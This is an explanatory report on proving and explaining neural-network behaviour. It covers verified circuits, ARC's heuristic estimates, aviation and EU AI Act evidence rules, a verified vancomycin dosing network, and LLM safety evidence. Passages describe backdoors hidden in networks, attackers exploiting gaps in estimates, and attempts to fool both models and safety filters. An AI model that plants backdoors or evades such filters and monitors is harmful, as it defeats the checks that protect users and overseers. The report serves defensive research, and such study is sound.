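Explanations of larger networks usually cover one behaviour on a limited set of inputs. Researchers look for a circuit, switch off the rest of the network, and check that the output stays about the same on some sample inputs. The circuit's output might still differ from the full network's on inputs very close to the samples.

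Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a verifier to rule this out. If $f_G$ is the full network and $f_C$ is the circuit with everything else switched off, they require

$$|f_C(z) - f_G(z)| \leq \delta \ \text{ for every } z \text{ in the neighbourhood},$$

where the outputs are scores for the correct category. To check this, they built a combined network that feeds the same input to the full network and to a copy of the circuit. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN then bounds the difference between the two scores. The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and considers one component at a time, removing it only if the verifier can still prove the match.

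The researchers compared this with the same search using sample inputs instead of proofs. They built each circuit for three images and counted it as a success if it matched the network throughout the neighbourhoods of all three. The networks had only 8 to 72 components.

| Images | Components in network | Average circuit size (sampled / proved) | Circuits that held (sampled / proved) | Seconds per circuit (sampled / proved) |
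|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% / 100% | 0.23 / 2,971 |
| MNIST handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% / 100% | 0.31 / 612 |
| Road signs | 48 | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% / 100% | 0.11 / 991 |
| Runway images | 8 | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% / 100% | 0.01 / 180 |

The proved circuits always succeed because the search accepts a removal only with a proof, so their success is less informative than how often ordinary circuits failed. The proved circuits were only slightly larger. In four out of five cases, a sampled circuit for handwritten digits stopped matching the network after a change of at most 0.01 in each pixel value.

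Many of these failures were probably changes in score too small to change the label. In another test on handwritten digits, the researchers required only that the winning category keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. Sampled circuits met this requirement in 73% of cases.

Larger neighbourhoods make the explanations less useful. When each pixel could change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the proved circuits for digits grew to an average of 29 of the network's 31 neurons, so they explained very little. The CIFAR-10 circuits also grew, to about 66 of the 72 components, when the researchers required them to work whatever values the rest of the network might take within the neighbourhood.

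Removing one component at a time can also leave a circuit larger than it needs to be. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a circuit whose output is true if an odd number of its parts are true. One part computes $x_2$ and two others both compute $x_1$. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the circuit outputs $x_2$. Removing either copy alone breaks the circuit, so the search would stop, even though removing both would leave a correct circuit with a single part. The researchers prove that this can't happen if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, and they identify conditions on the neighbourhoods that guarantee this.

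An attacker can't make a certified circuit stop matching the network by making small changes to the input, which makes the circuit a useful explanation for an auditor. But the certificate shows only that the two match. If a small change makes the network give a wrong answer, a faithful circuit gives much the same wrong answer. One could try to prove that the circuit is robust and transfer the result to the network, but proving the match requires analysing the whole network, so this would not make large networks easier to verify.

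### A verified circuit in a language model

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, applied a solver to circuits in language models. One task was to choose a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation, and another was to choose between two kinds of closing bracket. For each circuit, Somani tried to prove four properties:

- The circuit gives the same answer as a simple reference program on every prompt in a stated list.
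- Changing irrelevant parts of the prompt does not change the answer.
- Each connection in the circuit is necessary, in that removing it changes the answer to at least one prompt.
- The answer survives any small change to the circuit's final internal activity, the list of numbers from which it calculates its scores.

In a model with about 8,000 parameters, the solver proved all four for a quotation circuit with three connections and a bracket circuit with six. Each task had only 128 possible inputs.

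The second model was the size of the smallest GPT-2 and had 144 attention heads, the units that make up its attention layers. Somani had replaced some of its functions with ones that solvers handle more easily, and removed all 25 normalisation layers, which rescale the model's internal activity, with little loss of performance. Even so, circuits found in the usual way were not quite exact. A quotation circuit with 17 connections, chosen using 768 prompts, was right on 511 of 512 new prompts. A bracket circuit was right on all 512 but included every attention head in the model.

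Somani then changed the model to make a proof possible. He replaced the attention pattern in selected heads with a short program that picks out tokens by their identity and position, then trained only those heads' weights further. This produced a quotation circuit with three connections. The solver-based method proved all four properties of this circuit on 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. For the fourth property, the formula for linear models gives the exact worst case, because the circuit's scores are weighted sums of its final activity. On every prompt, each number in the final activity could change by at least 0.015 without affecting the answer.

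Solvers also found two counterexamples. The first refuted a program proposed as an explanation of a quotation circuit from earlier research. The program had agreed with the circuit on all the examples used to choose it. But given a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks, the program output a double mark and the circuit output a single one. The program's answer looks correct, so the program apparently described what the circuit should do rather than what it did. The second was an artificial input, at most three tokens long and outside the 1,280 prompts, on which the GPT-2-sized circuit failed.

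These proofs are much narrower than a proof that a language model resists attack. Somani stresses that they concern a modified model and a fixed list of prompts. Running the circuit would be enough to confirm the answers to the 1,280 prompts, but not to prove the fourth property, which covers infinitely many internal states. That property doesn't describe an attacker's options very well, because an attacker changes the text rather than the circuit's final activity.

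A proof about the circuit does not cover everything that could influence the full model's answer. Before the replacement, Somani switched off the two attention heads that seemed responsible for closing quotations, and the model still got 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right. It evidently had another way to do the task, which Somani left in place.

### The argument that proof is too strict

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work by Gross and colleagues, doubts that better explanations will ever make proofs practical for large networks. Its post *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, which accompanied their paper in 2024, argues that "the notion of proof is too strict". A proof must allow for every way parts of a network might interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with the behaviour being studied. Ruling out an interaction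 means proving that the network lacks a certain kind of structure, and such proofs are often extremely hard to find even in pure mathematics. For example, mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, as they would be if the digits were random, but they considered a proof out of reach when ARC wrote the post.

ARC proposes heuristic explanations instead, which give a best estimate on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what has been pointed out. The estimate may change when someone finds new structure. Interpretability researchers already reason like this informally. When they find that one neuron detects curves and passes this information to another, they assume, without first proving it, that no third neuron cancels the signal, unless they see evidence that one does.

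ARC produced a heuristic explanation of the networks that find the largest of four numbers. It loosely follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst case, and its accuracy estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

#### Measuring surprise

A revisable explanation needs some test of quality, or people could accept whichever one they liked. ARC's test is surprise accounting:

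$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

Surprise is measured in bits. An event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a fair coin landing heads carries one. The first term counts the coincidences that the explanation points out but doesn't account for. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems once we know those coincidences. These terms correspond roughly to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound.

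ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Two halves of the circuit receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, but its output is always true.

With no explanation, each of the $2^8 = 256$ possible inputs is equally likely to give true or false, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

A first explanation is that the final gate is an OR. It could have been an AND, so noticing this costs 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs true three-quarters of the time, which makes 256 true outputs less surprising:

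$$1 + 256 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.75} \approx 107.25 \text{ bits}.$$

Next, the NOT gates follow a pattern. The two halves have 15 pairs of corresponding positions. In the first layer, exactly one position in each pair has a NOT gate, and in later layers either both have one or neither does. This costs another 15 bits. It implies that the two halves tend to disagree, with a correlation that starts at −1 and halves at each layer, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. The chance that both halves are false drops from 0.25 to about 0.219, so the chance of a true output rises to about 0.781. The total is

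$$16 + 256 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.78125} \approx 107.17 \text{ bits},$$

which is hardly an improvement.

The last observation is that wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR. There are seven such pairs, so this adds 7 bits. It makes the second half the exact negation of the first, because "not both A and B" means the same as "not A or not B". The circuit therefore computes "X or not X", which is always true, so no surprise remains and the total is 23 bits.

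At 107.25 bits, the explanation implies that a true output is likely for any given input but not guaranteed, whereas at 23 bits it is a proof. ARC doesn't expect explanations to become proofs in general. For a circuit that computes a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, the best available explanation may be that the output looks random.

### ARC's results in 2025 and 2026

In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC set the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as one could by running it on random inputs for the same computing time. With $1/\epsilon^2$ random inputs, the expected squared error of sampling is $\epsilon^2$ times the variance of the output. ARC conjectures that a suitable estimator, given a short enough explanation of the network, can always match this accuracy.

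ARC's estimators must not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network has $n$ true-or-false inputs and a crude analysis suggests an average output of 0, but the output is 1 on all of 100 random inputs. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. ARC's estimator should return $100/2^n$, which is practically zero, unless it has an explanation of why the output is 1 elsewhere.

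The main appeal of these proofs is that they could cover events too rare to find by sampling. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is $10^{-18}$, so finding even one case by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ attempts. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million attempts in total, and multiply the results.

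*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) reached the target for one class of networks. Its method works with the statistics of each layer instead of individual inputs. For example, if a ReLU's input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output can be calculated without sampling as $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40. Values deeper in the network are not exactly normal, so the method also tracks correlations and more complicated departures from the normal distribution. Tracking more of these gives a better estimate but takes longer.

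For networks with $n$ units per layer and a fixed number of layers, the researchers proved that the time their method needs to reach a small error $\epsilon$ grows as $n/\epsilon^2$, compared with $n^2/\epsilon^2$ for sampling. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer outputs.

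However, these networks were untrained and had random weights. The guarantee is also an average over random choices of weights, so the estimate for a particular network could be far off. A trained network contains structure that somebody would have to find and explain. AIcrowd, a contest platform running a competition with ARC to improve the estimates, calls the same goal for trained networks "remarkably hard", and the competition begins with random ones. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. ARC doesn't think researchers are close to fully understanding even these.

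In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026), one of ARC's leaders, describes two bets behind its programme. Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but less likely than not that finding an explanation for a network isn't much harder than training it. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete.

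ARC expects a full explanation of a network to be perhaps as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, and to be read by a program instead of a person. Unlike most interpretability research, a successful version of this approach would give an auditor an estimate but no insight into why the estimate is right.

### Attackers look for the exception

A valid proof stays valid whatever anyone later learns about the network, but a heuristic estimate holds only until somebody finds structure that it left out, and attackers have reason to look for it. If a rarely active neuron cancels the curve detector, ignoring that neuron will barely affect an estimate of average behaviour, but an attacker can search for images that activate it. A hundred errors of 0.01 may add up to only 0.1 on typical inputs, but an attacker who controls the input may be able to make most of them have the same sign,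 which would bring the total much closer to 1.

An estimate of a network's error rate can be almost perfect and still miss a deliberate backdoor. Suppose a network has 100 true-or-false inputs and is correct on every combination of them except one secret combination. Estimating its error rate as zero would be wrong by only $2^{-100}$, about $10^{-30}$. No realistic test would detect the difference, but whoever planted the backdoor knows the combination. A sound verifier might run out of time on such a network, but it would never certify the network as correct on every input.

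ARC acknowledges part of this limitation. It expects an estimator based on an understanding of a network to answer many kinds of questions about it accurately, provided that they are "not adversarially selected". Yet ARC's proposed use of these estimators involves an adversary. One process would search for the kinds of input most likely to cause a catastrophe, while another trained the network to make catastrophes less likely on those inputs. Either process might exploit errors in the estimate instead of finding or removing real dangers. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of ARC's researchers, says that ARC plans to build an estimator that withstands this pressure but has not yet done so.

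Explanations might also leave out the behaviour that matters most. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critic points out that there is no obvious reason why a search for explanations of a network's good performance would also explain a hidden harmful tendency that contributes nothing to that performance. A backdoor is a clear example of such a tendency. An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the organisation now has much clearer answers to most such questions, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

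Someone who supplies a network can make its structure especially hard to find. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be rewritten so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If an attacker could do this to a network's weights, examining the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record structure as it forms. This could help a company that trains its own networks, but a customer who buys a finished network can't watch its training. ARC also doesn't require that an estimator be able to check the explanation it receives, so the customer might have to trust an explanation from the supplier, who could have planted a backdoor.

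## What regulators and developers accept as evidence

Like a customer who buys a finished network, a regulator often has to judge the network from the evidence its developer supplies. For ordinary aircraft software, the form of that evidence is well established. Engineers trace every requirement to the code that implements it, then test until every part of the code has run.

Neither step reveals much about a neural network. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and the avionics company Collins Aerospace, give two reasons: nobody can match an individual weight to a requirement, and a single test can achieve 100% coverage because every input passes through all the neurons.

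### Aviation

The latest finished guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is the second issue of a concept paper, dated March 2024. It sets objectives for developers and suggests ways to meet them. Most of the suggested evidence comes from tests. Developers define the conditions in which the network will operate, choose measures of robustness, and set acceptable levels. They then test the network on ordinary and extreme cases, including sensor noise, snow, fog, inputs unlike the training data, and adversarial examples.

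When developers test a network's stability, EASA wants the disturbances to represent real operating conditions. That would rule out relying on proofs about unrealistically small changes, such as the camera movements in the 2026 verification competition.

EASA calls formal methods "promising" for showing robustness, but says they seem limited to local evaluations. It describes using an optimisation program to search for inputs that fool the network, which the developer then adds to the training data. This is closer to an attack than a proof. In an earlier project with Collins Aerospace, EASA tried formal methods on a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. The methods helped check the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but the partners concluded that the tools needed further development to handle larger models.

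The guidance relies more on formal methods at a later stage, when developers convert a trained network to run on aircraft hardware. They have to show that the conversion preserved the network's properties, and EASA expects this to require specific techniques such as formal methods. Preservation is easier to specify than correctness because the two versions only have to agree within a tolerance, without anyone defining the right answer. EASA also wants developers to assess differences between the training and aircraft platforms, including their mathematical libraries. Szász and colleagues built backdoors that such differences activated.

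#### Limits on average error

EASA also asks for a numerical limit on how much worse a network might perform in service than in development. If $E_{\text{in}}$ is the error during development and $E_{\text{out}}$ is the expected error in operation, the developer should show that

$$P\left(|E_{\text{out}} - E_{\text{in}}| < \varepsilon\right) > 1 - \delta .$$

One classical formula for $\varepsilon$ is

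$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{d \log(2N/d) + \log(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $d$ measures how flexible the family of models is. It is the largest number of examples that models in the family could label in every possible way. With $d = 10{,}000$, a million examples and $\delta = 0.01$, the formula gives about 0.23. A network with 2% errors in development might therefore make 25% in service. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 would take about 1.2 billion examples.

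EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for large networks, and suggests a large separate test set instead. By a standard statistical bound, about 26,500 fresh test examples are enough for an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, however large the network is. But this limits only the average error on inputs like those in the test set, not the error on inputs an attacker chooses.

#### Explanations and restrictions

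European guidance also asks for explanations. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers and certifiers need enough technical detail to justify a model's behaviour, while pilots and other users need to be able to interpret its outputs. Suitable techniques include heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that most influenced the output, and extracting rules from a network. If full insight is impossible, EASA expects additional safety measures.

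Adebayo and colleagues showed that a heatmap is weak evidence on its own. EASA's definition of explainability requires the information to be reliable, but developers have to work out how to show that it is. Werner points out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) that no regulatory guidance covers the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives.

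EASA limits the risk partly by restricting where developers can use machine learning. It initially accepts no machine-learning components at the two highest assurance levels, which apply where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. It also excludes systems that keep learning in operation, which avoids the problem of retraining invalidating a proof. For the most critical functions, engineers must therefore still use conventional software, whose requirements they can trace to the code.

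For less critical functions, EASA allows developers to choose a simpler model with somewhat larger systematic errors if it meets the performance requirements. It notes that simpler models are usually easier to train and explain, and may generalise better. This permission does not amount to a general preference for rules.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual applications instead of general guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins gave the FAA a summary of the network's design and operating conditions, its training data, and test results showing that it met its requirements. The two then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy existing rules. They deliberately chose a low-criticality function, where the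 pilot makes the decision. The original algorithm presumably also provided a reference answer for each test, which a developer of a text classifier would not have.

#### Rules still in draft

Neither the European rules nor the main industry standard is final. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, September 2026) reported that comments had closed in March and that the agency still had to respond to them. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to specific areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released for comment a third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that can operate without a person present.

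The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are jointly writing a standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In an August 2025 presentation, Jahn (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with guidance on use cases to follow in 2027. Until the standard is published, it can't require proof, tests or any other evidence.

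EASA (2026) summarised its expectations for Asian and Pacific regulators in September. The list includes robustness testing, explanations suited to the context, human oversight and monitoring in service, but not formal proof.

### General standards and the AI Act

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is the international standard most directly concerned with proof. It describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving that neural networks are robust, but it doesn't require anyone to seek such a proof.

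The 2025 edition of the adversarial machine learning taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) names attacks and defences and sorts them by factors such as the attacker's goals and knowledge. This helps developers write a threat model, but the taxonomy is voluntary and sets no test that a system has to pass.

Under Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, providers must make systems classed as high-risk accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against adversarial examples and poisoned training data. The article does not require a proof or set a minimum certified accuracy, so a provider could rely on testing and other safeguards.

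Article 13 of the AI Act requires that organisations using a high-risk system be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must give them instructions that include the system's tested accuracy and robustness. This is much less than an explanation of the computation inside a network. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives a broader reason for regulation: it's often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone was treated unfairly.

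The Commission gives software that sorts job applicants' CVs as an example of a high-risk system. Applicants have an incentive to attack this kind of language system, since they could try different wordings until their score improved. A proof covering a list of synonyms might support a claim of robustness, but Article 15 leaves the provider to argue that the list is adequate.

Neither article applies to such a system yet, because an amendment to the Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products.

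A draft European standard may make "appropriate" more precise. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* covers the cybersecurity of AI systems, including adversarial examples, and is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a defence achieves its goal. It is expected to be published in January 2027.

### A proof about drug doses

A proof can be strong evidence when engineers can describe both the system and the harm in equations. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to choose doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. The paper proves that, in a simplified model of the body, the network's doses never push the concentration above a set limit, however long the treatment lasts.

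The network sets a dose every 12 hours based on five numbers: the drug's current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 ReLUs. The researchers trained it on 50 simulated patients whose doses came from a rule-based program.

In their model of the body, a dose $D$ produces the following concentration after time $t$:

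$$C(D,t) = \frac{D\,k_a}{V(k_a-k_e)}\left(e^{-k_e t}-e^{-k_a t}\right).$$

Here $k_a$ and $k_e$ describe how quickly the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and $V$ is the volume in which it spreads. The concentration rises to a peak and then falls. The peak is proportional to the dose, so we can write it as $pD$, where $p$ is a constant for each patient.

If $c$ is the current concentration and $f(c)$ is the network's dose, the network has to satisfy

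$$c + p\,f(c) \leq C_{\text{safe}} \quad \text{for every } c \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } C_{\text{safe}} .$$

Suppose the limit is 20 units and each 100 mg raises the peak by 2 units. At a concentration of 15 units, the network may give at most 250 mg.

This condition on a single dose is enough to cover any number of doses. Doses must be at least as far apart as the time a dose takes to peak, so the earlier doses are all wearing off when the patient receives a new one. Their combined contribution can't rise above $c$ again, and the new dose adds at most $p\,f(c)$. The total therefore stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies.

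The verification uses three programs. The researchers wrote the condition in a language called Vehicle, which translates it for the other two. Marabou checks that the network satisfies the condition for all permitted values of the five inputs. Rocq, a proof assistant that checks each step of a mathematical argument, confirms that the condition keeps the concentration safe indefinitely. Rocq is needed because Marabou can handle only linear conditions, while the model of the body contains exponentials and the treatment has no fixed end.

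#### Weak links

Sirman and colleagues identify the connection between the programs as a weakness. Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an assumption, without a certificate it could check. A bug in Marabou or in Vehicle's translation could therefore invalidate the whole proof. This is a realistic concern because an earlier version of Marabou produced false proofs for other networks.

The researchers also had to change the condition because Marabou could not handle "less than or equal to" correctly here. They used strict inequalities and treated concentrations within 1% of the limit separately. In that range, the network must choose a dose below a tiny threshold, which counts as zero. A real device would also have to treat such a dose as zero and give no drug.

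The theorem's total also includes only doses the controller has given. Drug already in the patient's blood affects the choice of the first dose but isn't added to the total. The same reasoning would cover this earlier drug if its concentration could only fall, but the published theorem doesn't include this case.

The proof covers only overdoses, not whether the treatment works. A controller that never gave any drug would satisfy the safety condition. The researchers did not evaluate how well their network treats patients, because they only wanted to show that the method is possible. In *Science of Safe AI*, Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) note that regulators traditionally judge medical systems by clinical trials and statistical validation, which this proof could not replace.

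Whether the guarantee holds also depends on which input an attacker changes. Marabou checks every permitted temperature, cell count, age and weight, so false values within those ranges can't cause an overdose in the model, though they might lead to too little treatment. But a false concentration can cause an overdose. In the example above, if the true concentration is 15 but the sensor reads 5, the network may give 750 mg, which could raise the concentration to 30, above the limit of 20.

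A simple rule could provide the same protection without a proof about the network. A few lines of code could reduce any larger dose to

$$\frac{C_{\text{safe}} - c}{p} .$$

The argument that Rocq checked applies to any method of choosing doses that meets the condition, so the network could then be any size. An auditor would only have to check the rule and the program that enforces it. Verifying the network has the advantage of showing that it doesn't need correction, but verification isn't the only way to make the whole system safe.

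### Evidence for large language models

There is no comparable formula for the harm caused by a chatbot's answer. In *Science of Safe AI*, a report on a workshop of about 80 people, Alur and colleagues describe safety as less well-defined for chatbots than for robots and other physical systems. They say verification provides guarantees but scales poorly and often can't handle properties that depend on meaning. Both problems apply to current large language models, which are far bigger than any network in the 2026 verification competition.

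Developers rely mainly on attacking their own models, filtering prompts and answers, and monitoring use, and to a lesser extent on interpretability. These methods can reduce harm, but none formally guarantees how the model will behave.

Attack testing can't show that a model is safe. Alur and colleagues note that reliance on handcrafted prompts has limited jailbreak tests. A test's result may therefore depend as much on the testers' ingenuity as on the model's robustness. Alur and colleagues call for defences that also work against threats absent from training.

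A filter can block a harmful answer after the model produces it, so a system with a filter can be safer than the model alone. But a filter that classifies answers by meaning is usually a neural network too, and an attacker can try to fool both.

Monitoring during use covers inputs that nobody tested. Its main limitation, according to Alur and colleagues, is that the right answer isn't available at the time. For example, a monitor can easily detect that a chatbot has recommended a dose of vancomycin, but whether the dose is safe depends on facts about the patient that may not appear in the conversation.

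Interpretability could in principle reveal a danger before anyone finds an attack that triggers it. But the workshop's participants listed interpretability's role in defending language models as an open research question, and the researchers who traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku were similarly cautious.

### Using a model to prove software correct

Language models can produce formal guarantees about other programs. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced a project that used a model to verify 123 software libraries. These proofs cover the libraries, not the model that wrote them.

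Verifying a model requires proving a statement about its weights, such as that no permitted change to a prompt alters its answer, while verifying a software library requires proving a statement about its code, such as that it never reads memory it shouldn't. A language model can search for the proof about the library, and a much smaller program can check it, like the gatekeeper in Omohundro's proposal. The language model's reliability then affects how often the search succeeds, but not whether an accepted proof is valid.

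EASA applies a similar principle to the AI tools that aviation companies use. A tool may not need formal approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on the output for safety without such a check. A machine-checked proof fits this rule unusually well, because checking it takes far less judgement than checking most other work.

People still have to check that the proof is about the right property. Suppose a function should return the larger of two positive numbers, and a model proves that the result is never smaller than either of them. A function that adds the numbers also has this property, so the proof could be valid even if the code were wrong. The specification must also require the result to be one of the two inputs. If a model writes both the specification and the proof, somebody has to read the specification, however reliable the checker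 is.

The same approach could help with simple language systems. A language model could write a spam filter as a set of patterns, along with a proof that the filter blocks every listed spelling of certain words. The owner could then trust that guarantee without trusting the model. But if the owner used the language model itself to classify messages, the proof would not apply, and an attacker could look for a wording that fools the model.
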